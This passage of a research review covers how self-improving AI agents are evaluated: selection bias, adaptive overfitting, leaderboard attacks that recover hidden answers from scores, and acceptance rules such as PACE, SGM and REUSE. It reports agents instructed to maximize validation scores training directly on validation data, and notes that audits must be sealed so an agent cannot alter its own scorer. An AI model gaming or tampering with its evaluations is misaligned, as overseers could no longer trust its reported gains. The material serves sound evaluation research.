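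If new tasks are scarce, a team can divide the ones it has. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, propose a method called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of questions that the search never used. SIREN splits the pool in half at random. The scores s on one half give each candidate k a weight

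q_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole shortlist and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. SIREN then uses these weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. The weights change smoothly with the scores, which makes it easier to calculate a reliable confidence interval when candidates are almost tied.

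Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open-weight language models, two methods of searching for better prompts, and four search budgets. They compared it with reporting the highest score in the shortlist. For each combination of subject and search method, the highest score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's errors averaged between −0.2 and +0.1 points. The highest score correctly indicated whether the tuned prompts beat the default in 109 of 176 comparisons, compared with 167 for SIREN.

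These results exaggerate the selection bias because the reference value is the average that SIREN's own weighting rule would give over a very large number of splits, not the true performance of the winning prompt. With scores between 0 and 1 and τ set to 1, the rule gives candidates similar weights, so one that scores 40% gets only 1.22 times the weight of one that scores 20%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and part of the gap between it and the highest score is the real advantage of picking a better prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the differences can include this effect.

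Another method in their comparison gives a better idea of the bias because it never scores a prompt on the questions used to pick it. It picks the highest-scoring prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over several splits. Reporting the highest score on the full pool gave results only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. Some of that difference may arise because picking a prompt is less reliable with half the questions, so the selection bias in these experiments was probably less than one point on average.

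## What happens when the same held-out tasks are used repeatedly

Selection bias would arise even if the proposer wrote all the candidates before the first test. In a real loop, the proposer writes each candidate after receiving the earlier candidates' scores. If the loop keeps using the same tasks, later candidates can overfit to them, which is called adaptive overfitting. In theory, this error can grow far larger than selection bias, but most attempts to measure it have found little.

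### What counts as held out

Tasks can be hidden from the proposer and still not be held out for a candidate. They must also be statistically independent of everything that shaped the candidate: the incumbent, the training data of the proposer's language model, the proposer's random choices, the search tasks and any earlier test results. In other words, a different draw of tasks from the same population would not have changed the candidate.

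The independence of the evaluation tasks can fail during the loop or before it starts, for example if the language model was trained on the benchmark's answers. Sun and colleagues therefore make two separate assumptions: that the tasks are independent of the starting system and everything the proposer starts with, and that the search gets no information about the tasks except which candidates were promoted.

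When the tasks are independent of a candidate, its expected score equals its true performance. If k candidates are all fixed in advance, the chance that any of their scores on n tasks is off by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n)

To keep every score within 5 points with 95% probability, this formula requires 738 tasks for one candidate, 1,614 for 80 and 2,119 for 1,000. Testing 1,000 candidates therefore takes only about three times as many tasks as testing one, as long as nobody writes a candidate in response to the results.

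### How feedback ends the independence

Suppose a proposer sees only the total scores on 100 held-out tasks, never the tasks themselves. It writes two candidates independently of the tasks, one with a new file viewer and one that retries failed edits. The candidate with the file viewer scores 62 and the other scores 58, so the proposer builds a third candidate on the file viewer. With a different draw of 100 tasks, the candidate that retries edits might have scored higher, and the third would have been built on that one instead. The third candidate therefore depends on which tasks were drawn, so its score on them is no longer an independent check.

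Scores alone can reveal a test's answers. If the test has 100 yes/no questions, a proposer can change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. This gives it every answer after at most 101 submissions, without reading any of the questions.

A less obvious method also works. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine learning competitions, where a public leaderboard scores each submission on hidden answers. Their attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the majority vote of the kept guesses on each question. With 100 questions, a kept guess has about 54 right answers on average, so each of its answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The vote adds up these small advantages:

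| Random submissions | Expected best single score | Expected score of the majority vote | Vote's score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 71% | 50% |
| 400 | 65% | 86% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 96% | 50% |

The second column shows only selection bias, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The vote's advantage grows roughly with the square root of that number until the score nears 100%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. The leaderboard score improved steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at about 50%.

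A loop does something similar if it merges many edits that each scored slightly above average. The resemblance is limited, though, because random guesses on yes/no questions are right half the time, while a random edit to a coding agent almost never helps it fix a bug.

### The argument from adaptive data analysis

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turned this problem into a general theory. Applied to a loop, the argument has four premises:

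1. The evaluator has n tasks, drawn at random from the population, and must estimate each candidate's true performance from them.
2. If all the candidates are fixed before the draw, their average scores are reliable even when the number of candidates is exponential in n.
3. An adaptive proposer writes each candidate after seeing earlier scores. The candidate then depends on the tasks, so the second premise gives no assurance about its score.
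4. Some proposers can exploit this dependence. From a number of exact scores proportional to n, they can reconstruct nearly the whole data set, and then construct a candidate whose score is badly wrong.

An evaluator who reports exact average scores on n held-out tasks can't guarantee their accuracy against every possible proposer for more than roughly n candidates. Fresh tasks for each candidate would solve the problem, but 80 candidates would need 80 test sets.

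Adding random noise to each score helps, because the answers then depend very little on any single task and the proposer has trouble learning about individual tasks. Dwork and colleagues proved that an efficient method of this kind can handle roughly n² adaptive queries. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient method can stay accurate for much more than n³. The attacker in the proof recovers the hidden data points one by one, using about n² queries for each. Once it knows almost all of them, it can easily ask a question that the evaluator will get wrong. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) later lowered the limit to about n², which nearly matches what the noisy method achieves.

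These limits assume a standard result from cryptography holds and that the attacker knows the population the data come from. The fourth premise is the weak point in applying them to a real loop, because it only requires that a harmful proposer exists, and a language model trying to fix bugs isn't running an attack designed to extract hidden data. The theory rules out a guarantee that covers every proposer, but it doesn't predict how much an ordinary one will overfit.

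### Counting what the proposer could have learned

A guarantee is still possible if the proposer learns little enough from the feedback. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, start from the fact that k bits of feedback can take at most 2^k values. Once the proposer's other inputs and random choices are fixed, each possible feedback history leads to one candidate. We could in principle list all these candidates before drawing the tasks, so the formula for candidates fixed in advance applies to all of them.

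Let M be the set of possible histories and |M| their number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score of every candidate on the list is within

√( ln(2|M| / δ) / (2n) )

of its true performance. This is the description-length bound. It doesn't matter how clever the proposer is, as long as the feedback is its only source of information about the tasks. For a loop that tests 80 candidates, with δ at 5%, the bound gives:

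| What the proposer learns | Possible histories | Bound with 200 tasks | Bound with 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one candidate, fixed in advance) | 1 | 9.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Which candidates won promotion, at most ten | 1.9 trillion | 28 points | 5.7 points |
| One yes/no answer per candidate | 2^80 | 38 points | 7.7 points |
| Every exact score | over 10^184 | over 100 points | 26 points |

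These numbers are worst-case bounds, not expected errors. With 200 tasks, the bound is too wide to be useful even with the strictest kind of feedback. With 5,000 tasks, the bound is useful if feedback is restricted, but nearly meaningless otherwise. REUSE, the acceptance rule of Sun and colleagues, relies on the same kind of counting.

### The Ladder

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy for the leaderboard problem, keeps the number of histories small by reporting a new score only when it beats the best so far by a set margin. If the best score is 60 and the margin is 5 points, the Ladder reports 60 for a candidate that scores 40 or 64. For a candidate that scores 66, it reports 65, because it also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. On a 100-point scale, the reported score can then change only about 20 times, however many candidates the proposer tries.

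With a suitable margin, the error in the reported best score is at most of the order of

( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)

after k submissions. The error grows with the logarithm of k, whereas the majority-vote attack can produce an error of order √(k/n) on an ordinary leaderboard. The hardness results don't apply because the Ladder gives an accurate score only for the best candidate so far, not for all of them. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the error to about n^(−0.4) by adding randomness.

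The drawback is that the proposer gets no credit for small real improvements. A fixed margin is also hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that requires a lead of one standard error, measured on the same examples. They call this test mainly heuristic because it ignores repeated testing and adaptive choice. In a replay of 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

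The protection weakens if one competitor has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A loop that runs several proposers in parallel and pools their findings should therefore use one Ladder for all of them.

Another method, Thresholdout, from the 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues, suits loops that have both search tasks and held-out tasks. The evaluator compares a candidate's average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the search-task average, which the proposer already knows. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Only candidates that overfit the search tasks use up the budget, so a proposer that rarely produces them can test a very large number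 of candidates.

### When the agent can extend its own list of candidates

A self-modifying agent may keep expanding the set of predictors it could become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) examine when generalization guarantees still hold under such expansion in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They measure the capacity of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A family with VC dimension 20 can fit some set of 20 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on those examples is not evidence of skill.

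Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee covering every possible data distribution exists if and only if the set of all predictors an agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes has a finite VC dimension. Their example is a learner that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the degree by one whenever that looks useful. The guarantee holds if the degree is capped, but otherwise the learner can eventually fit any set of labels, even though each step looked like an improvement. The agent in their model has to prove that an edit immediately raises its utility, but this doesn't prevent the failure because the proof concerns the evidence at hand and not the population.

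The proposed Two-Gate rule accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The change must keep the learner inside a family of limited capacity, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. It must also reduce the error on the validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is an upper bound that holds, with high probability, on the gap between measured and true error across the whole family. The measured errors of the old and new versions can each be off by at most ε, so the true error must fall by at least τ. Because ε covers the entire family, the loop can test any number of changes on the same validation data. If τ is 2 points and the starting error is 40%, the loop can accept at most 20 changes.

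The theorem's dividing line between finite and infinite capacity has little practical importance for a coding agent. If the language model is fixed and the harness can't exceed 100 kilobytes, there are at most about 2^800,000 possible agents. That number is finite, but the description-length bound would still require about 110 million tasks to guarantee scores within 5 points of true performance. The agent's capacity relative to the number of tasks is what matters in practice, and nobody knows how to measure that well for a program built around a language model.

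The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean an agent will overfit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case bounds would predict. Their result supports limiting how far an agent can grow on a small amount of evidence, but it doesn't show that current agents have grown too far. The Two-Gate guarantee assumes the tasks come from an unchanging population and the agent can't rewrite the rule.

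### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

The best-known evidence against severe adaptive overfitting comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures to collect 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then used them to test models from a decade of research.

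Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet when models were tested on new images. Chance alone can't explain this, since the sampling error on the new sets was about one point. Either the models had overfitted the old test images, or the new images were harder.

Recht and colleagues distinguished these explanations by comparing models. Later models came after many more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so adaptive overfitting should have made their accuracy fall more on new images. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% on the old images to 44.0% on the new ones, while that of the best model on the original set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all the ImageNet models, each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new set.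 On CIFAR-10, it went with 1.7 extra points. The ranking of models hardly changed on either benchmark.

The CIFAR-10 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the best model was already close to 100% on the old images. Its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much older network's error rate about doubled. Still, the rankings are stable however we measure the drop. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest new images, so harder images are the more likely explanation for the drop. This is encouraging for a loop that compares a candidate with an incumbent, because the improvements were real even though the absolute scores were too high.

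Evidence from competitions is more mixed. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues wrote that Kaggle's final results frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) later compared public and final results in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Their study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Because the comparison was systematic, it deserves more weight than reports from individual competitions.

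Bertran and colleagues also review possible reasons why reuse does so little harm. Competing models often make the same mistakes, so testing many of them is like testing a few. Questions with many possible answers also make attacks such as the majority vote less effective. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers effectively run the Ladder themselves, because they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. However, a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues found that tuning model settings often caused overfitting, which was usually mild but sometimes made the chosen settings worse than the defaults.

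### Research agents with and without access to the validation data

Bertran and colleagues tested whether AI research agents overfit in the same way. An agent running on a Claude Opus model repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and received that model's score on a validation set. The eight datasets ranged from census data and images to text for language modelling. Seven of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and the language-modelling set had 5 million tokens. The agent could not read the validation examples, and it never received scores from a separate holdout set.

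Validation and holdout results stayed close together over up to several hundred rounds per dataset. To find out why, Bertran and colleagues had a language model condense the agent's strategy into 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent tried to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data alone. The fresh agent matched the original validation result to within 5% at 38 of the 41 points where the first agent had set a new record. Without a summary, it only reached the level of the first agent's first attempt. The summaries evidently carried the useful part of the search, and they had little room for details of individual validation examples.

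In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far. Holdout results with this one-bit version of the Ladder were as good as or slightly better than those with full scores on all eight datasets. The restriction also made the description-length bound usable. With 50 rounds, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, the bound is at most 4.7 points, and a sharper formula for classification roughly halves it at high accuracies. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points.

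Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what. For several datasets, they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels that an agent could memorize. Some agents trained directly on the validation examples. At 38 of the 102 checkpoints, the validation result beat the holdout result by more than 10%. A fresh agent working from a 128-token summary fell short of the original validation result at all 38 of these checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

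Claude may already have known these public datasets from its training, which could explain the good results. Bertran and colleagues argue against this because the agents improved gradually and very short summaries worked less well, but they agree that only newly collected data could settle the question. The short summaries don't provide a strong formal guarantee either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the bound for a 32-token message is about 20 points. The close match between validation and holdout results is better evidence.

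### What separates the two outcomes

The clearest difference between the two sets of experiments is access to individual examples. An agent that can read the validation examples can train on them directly, but one that sees only scores gets about 12 bits of information per round from a set of 5,000 examples and would need something like the majority-vote attack to infer the answers from those scores. Bertran and colleagues changed the access, the instructions and sometimes the data together, so their results don't show the effect of an aggressive instruction alone.

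Whether an improvement carries over to new examples also depends on the kind of change. When the validation set is used to choose a better optimizer or a larger batch size, the choice is between a few general strategies and tends to work equally well on new examples, whereas memorising labels only helps on the examples they came from.

Coding agents that improve themselves share features with both groups. The Darwin Gödel Machine's proposer is given failed tasks and their private tests, the kind of access that let the research agents overfit, and it works with at most 200 tasks instead of thousands of examples. But the main changes it found, such as viewing a file by line numbers, are general and would fit into a very short summary. An agent that had never seen the tasks could try to rebuild the harness from that summary. If the rebuilt harness matched the original score, the gain would be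 unlikely to come from details of the particular tasks.

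## Acceptance rules that limit false promotions

Most self-improving systems promote any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. This rule lets through many useless changes, because even they move the score a little. For example, a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent might get different results on 20 tasks out of 100, with each of those 20 equally likely to favour either version. The total scores would then tie 18% of the time, and the candidate would come out ahead 41% of the time. A loop that tested 30 such candidates, each on fresh tasks, would promote about 12 of them. Even a candidate that is truly 2 points worse would have a 29% chance of promotion.

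*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such a loop to a scientist who runs many experiments and believes the ones that seem to have worked. Stricter acceptance rules require stronger evidence before a promotion. They prevent most false promotions, but also reject some real improvements and often need more test runs.

### Paired comparison and the sign test

A paired comparison runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where their results differ, since the others don't show which version is better. A task that only the candidate solves is a win, and one that only the incumbent solves is a loss.

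The sign test then calculates how often a useless candidate would do this well by luck. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each differing task is at best a fair coin toss. With n₊ wins on M differing tasks, the probability of at least that many wins is

p = P( Binomial(M, ½) ≥ n₊ )

Suppose the candidate has 14 wins and 6 losses. Of the 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 coin tosses, 60,460 contain at least 14 heads, so p is 0.058. A rule that promotes at p ≤ 0.05 would reject this candidate, even though it leads by 8 points on a test of 100 tasks. With 15 wins and 5 losses, p would be 0.021 and the candidate would pass.

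The same lead in total score can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the wins and losses behind it. The file viewer raised the coding agent's score from 60 to 64. The p-value is 0.25 if that gain came from 12 wins and 8 losses, but 0.06 if it came from 4 wins and no losses.

At the 5% limit, a useless candidate passes at most 5% of the time, down from 41%. But the test also misses most small improvements. A candidate that is truly 2 points better, and again differs from the incumbent on about 20% of tasks, would pass the simple rule 63% of the time. It would pass the sign test less than 10% of the time with 100 tasks and a little over 60% with 2,000.

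The sign test also requires the evaluator to fix the number of tasks in advance. If the evaluator instead checks p after every task and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the error rate rises above 5%, because each check is another chance for a candidate to pass by luck. Fixing the number can waste money when each task costs several dollars, since an obviously good or bad candidate doesn't need the full test.

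### The betting test in PACE

PACE, ZayxShawn's acceptance rule, lets the evaluator stop at any time. It treats each task on which the candidate and the incumbent get different results as a bet on the candidate. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of the current wealth on each bet, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. PACE promotes the candidate once the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

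The bet is fair if the candidate is no better than the incumbent, because the average multiplier is then ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts from 1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is therefore at most 5%, however often the evaluator looks at the results.

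Eight straight wins are enough for promotion, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. So are 11 wins and 2 losses, which give 21.6. The candidate with 14 wins and 6 losses would reach only 4.6, and it would need 18 wins to make up for 6 losses. PACE is therefore much stricter than the sign test when results are close, but it needs few comparisons when the candidate is far better.

The size of the stake also affects how small a gain the test can detect. With the current stake, wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 20% of all tasks, this requires a real gain of about 5 points. With a smaller gain, wealth tends to shrink and may never reach 20, however many tasks the test contains. Smaller stakes would detect smaller gains but take longer to confirm large ones.

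ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model proposed edits to their prompts. The loop reused the same 40 school mathematics problems for every decision. Another 120 problems, kept out of the loop, served as an audit. A promotion counted as false if it didn't raise accuracy on the audit problems.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so there was one large improvement to find. Over five runs with each of the two larger models, the simple rule made three or more promotions per run on average. Of these, 42% were false with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 3-billion-parameter model. In every run, PACE made exactly one promotion, which removed the harmful instruction. It also used about 18% fewer test runs. With the smaller model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the larger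 model, the average gain was 54 points under the simple rule and 74 under PACE, but the simple rule's results varied so much that five runs are too few to establish a difference. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE on both models.

In the other experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. Over three runs per model, the simple rule made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. PACE made at most one promotion in three runs. The smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy under the simple rule, while the largest lost nothing even though all its promotions were false. These percentages are a poor measure of damage, because a promotion that changes nothing also counts as false and 120 problems are too few to show whether a small edit helped or hurt.

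PACE also missed part of a real gain. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, the simple rule improved accuracy by 18 points, while PACE improved it by 14.

### Limiting errors over a whole run

The guarantee in PACE covers each decision separately. If a loop tests 80 useless candidates, each with a 5% chance of promotion, it makes four false promotions on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 98%.

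The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false promotion in 80 tests below 5%, each test's error rate is limited to 0.0625%. A candidate that differs from the incumbent on 20 tasks would then need to win at least 18 of them. The correction also requires knowing in advance how many tests the loop will make.

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues avoids that requirement by giving each test a smaller share of the budget than the one before. If δ is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run, one of their schedules gives the k-th test the limit

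α_k = δ / ( k(k + 1) )

These limits add up to δ even if the loop never ends. If δ is 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth.

In SGM, the proposer may use development data to select a candidate. SGM then freezes the current version and the candidate, reserves part of the error budget and collects new paired results for the final test. A failed or interrupted test still uses up its share of the budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count. The audit must also be sealed so that the agent can't change the scorer, the test data or the record of used budget. If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability of ever promoting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

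Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier. SGM promoted a candidate with a lower learning rate, which won 3,941 of 25,000 paired draws and lost 954, a gain of 12 points. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but SGM rejected it because it won 401 draws and lost 405. On a separate set of images, that candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent, so rejecting it gave up almost no improvement.

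Each of these tests took about half a minute of computing, while all the training took about four hours. Testing coding agents can be much more expensive. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of about $6 per task, running a single version on 25,000 tasks would cost about $146,000.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts SGM to changes in an agent's harness. The limits in this version shrink more slowly over long runs, in proportion to 1 / (k log²(k + 1)). The rule also subtracts an allowance for how much the change might shift the distribution of results. Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the combination safe. The individual statistical tools have proofs, but these assume that the agent doesn't alter its setting, and a self-modifying agent helps create the situations in which its later versions are tested.

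### How REUSE handles a fixed test set

SGM needs new evidence for each candidate, which is hard to provide if a team has only one benchmark. REUSE, the acceptance rule of Sun and colleagues, uses the same n tasks throughout the run. It relies on the two assumptions described earlier: independent tasks, and no feedback except promotion decisions. For pass/fail tasks, each round works as follows:

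1. The proposer writes K candidates, using development data and the earlier promotion decisions.
2. REUSE runs the candidates and the incumbent on all n tasks and applies the sign test to each candidate.
3. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most δ/2, where δ is the error budget for that comparison.
4. REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest measured gain. If none passes, the incumbent stays.
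5. The proposer learns the decision but no scores.

REUSE uses the other half of δ to compute lower bounds on the real gains. It adds these bounds up over the run to also give the evaluator, but not the proposer, a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement.

The error budget in round t, after p earlier promotions, is

δ = α · w_t · v_p / ( C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) )

where α is the permitted chance of any error in the run. The weight w_t divides it among the rounds by the same schedule as in SGM, 1/(t(t + 1)). The weight v_p divides it among the possible numbers of earlier promotions and equals 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the promotions happened, and K^p is the number of ways to choose the winners. Together they count every promotion history that could have led to this point. The remaining factor of K covers the candidates in the current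 round.

If each round tests eight candidates and three have been promoted before round 50, there are 9.4 million possible histories by that round and therefore 75 million possible comparisons in it. Because we could in principle list them all before drawing the tasks, as with the description-length bound, each comparison is an ordinary sign test. The error budget covers all of them, including those never run, so with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

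The price is that REUSE can only detect fairly large improvements. If d is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ, the smallest gain that REUSE reliably detects is roughly

√( 2d · ln(2/δ) / n )

With α = 0.05, K = 8, d = 0.1 and n = 2,000, δ is 0.0016 in round 1 and the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points. In round 50, after three promotions, δ is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the smallest detectable gain is 5.7 points. δ has shrunk by a factor of over 100 billion, but the smallest detectable gain has only about doubled because it depends on the logarithm of δ.

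A small test set makes this much worse. With 200 tasks and versions whose results differ on 20% of them, the same formula requires a gain of 12 points in round 1 and 26 points in round 50. The formula is only approximate for small tests, but a coding agent that already solves 70% of its tasks is unlikely to find many improvements that large.

A loop can reduce the problem by submitting fewer candidates. If it improves a draft on development data and submits one version at a time, K falls to 1 and only submissions count as rounds. With 2,000 tasks and d = 0.1, the fourth submission, after three promotions, needs a gain of about 3.1 points.

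Sun and colleagues also prove that a wide class of threshold rules must become stricter in much the same way. Their proof uses a proposer that attaches random, useless features to small real improvements and records which ones win promotion. It then submits a candidate that adds only the useless features from the winners. This candidate has no real advantage, but it scores well for the same reason as the majority vote of random guesses. If the threshold rises too slowly, the attack almost always succeeds. An ordinary proposer wouldn't do this, so the proof shows why a guarantee against every possible proposer requires stricter thresholds, but it doesn't show that real loops need such a guarantee.

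### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a table of measurements such as elevation and soil type that a classifier uses to predict which kind of forest covers a piece of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model with 7 billion parameters proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. The test set had 2,000 examples in one set of 30 runs and 10,000 in another, and a further 50,000 examples measured the real gain. The results with 2,000 test examples were:

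| Acceptance rule | Real gain | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Worst promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it scores higher | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | −0.89 points |
| PACE-style (each test at 5%) | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 | −0.34 points |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 | +0.86 points |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 | +1.20 points |

The PACE-style rule used a paired test of fixed size instead of the betting test. The best-of-eight rule made at least one false promotion in each of its 30 runs, and 19% of its promotions were false. Yet it ended with the same real gain as REUSE, because each harmful promotion lost less than one point and later improvements made up for the losses. With 10,000 test examples, it made 71 false promotions and its gain again matched that of REUSE, at 7.19 points.

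The simple rule's test score overstated its final gain by 0.43 points with 2,000 examples and 0.15 points with 10,000, compared with about 0.05 for REUSE at both sizes. Selection bias and adaptive overfitting together therefore added less than half a point to a gain of 7, even after 200 rounds in which the proposer saw test scores.

The comparison between REUSE and the Bonferroni-style rule is less informative than it looks because their search procedures differed. In REUSE, the proposer built up a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only when it looked clearly better, which happened about four times per run in a smaller follow-up with the same settings. Each submission could combine several small improvements into one large enough to detect, while the Bonferroni-style rule was applied to small edits one at a time. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that tested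 a candidate every round, it made only 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule. The drafts and the development data probably explain much of REUSE's success.

Adjusting a classifier's settings is also much simpler than rewriting an agent's code. Sun and colleagues haven't yet tested REUSE on agents, where test sets of 10,000 tasks would be very expensive.

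### What false promotions cost and what strict rules miss

Gao and colleagues compared acceptance rules on agent harnesses, using two language models and three benchmarks of reading and programming tasks. Each run had 30 rounds and up to 200 validation tasks, and the gains below come from 300 other tasks. These are averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark, with five runs of each:

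| Acceptance rule | Final gain | Promotions without a real gain | Share of improving candidates promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 points | 46% | 51% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM with a Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM with a Bernstein test | 0 points | none made | 0% |

TRUST, the rule that Gao and colleagues propose, is designed to limit the share of promotions that are seriously harmful, not to prevent every false promotion. Each promotion makes later tests less strict. The formal guarantee is weak, since the settings in this experiment allowed 30% of promotions to lose 10 points or more, but the actual results were far better.

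The simple rule and TRUST ended with similar results, although one promoted half of the improving candidates and the other only a seventh. Large improvements are the easiest to detect, so a strict rule can miss many small ones and still do well. The two SGM versions were so strict that they made only three promotions between them in all their runs, and avoiding false promotions achieves little if the agent never changes.

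The simple rule did better than TRUST in two of the six combinations, which the averages don't show. On a benchmark of reading and arithmetic, it gained 36 points with one of the models, compared with 31 for TRUST. On a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several texts, it gained 8 points with the same model, compared with 12 for TRUST.

False promotions did much more damage in an experiment with a very small test. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote its own prompt. Each new prompt had to improve the mathematics score by at least 2 points without lowering the general knowledge score by more than 2 points. One acceptance rule promoted the first candidate prompt that beat the current one on three mathematics problems and did no worse on a small set of general questions. Over three runs, 18 of its 22 promotions didn't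 meet the requirement, and the final prompts scored on average 0.8 points lower in mathematics than the initial ones. With the same testing budget, scoring every candidate on every task led to a gain of 5.3 points.

Test size probably explains much of the difference between this result and the one on Covertype. A candidate that is 5 points worse can easily win on three problems, but it has almost no chance on 2,000. When the test is large, the simple rule still promotes useless changes but rarely seriously harmful ones. A strict rule is therefore most useful when the test is small, although that is also when it misses the most improvements.

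Wu and colleagues measured those missed improvements in simulations that mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. SGM made a false promotion in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with about 4% for a rule that tested each candidate at the 5% level. But SGM ended with a lower score in all four settings, because it also rejected more real improvements and nearly all the false promotions it avoided were harmless. In these simulations, the betting test had a 29% chance of accepting a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons at the 5% level, but only 4.6% at the limit for the tenth test. Even the best possible test with the same 512 comparisons would have had less than a 15% chance at that limit.

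In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, a loop adjusted the settings of a program for numerical integration. A rule based on only eight comparisons made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. SGM made none in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. When the experiment required more precise answers, the eight-comparison rule made no false promotions either. Both rules then reached the same result, so SGM's extra testing brought no benefit.

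A strict acceptance rule can be too slow to use. Sengupta left the acceptance test for harness changes out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for everything else combined. In a separate run on 52 software tasks, no changes passed the test, so the agent ran in the same configuration as the control. The agent solved 36 tasks and the control solved 29, a gap that Sengupta attributes to chance. The full system's reported lead over the control was smaller, at five tasks, so it could easily be chance as well.

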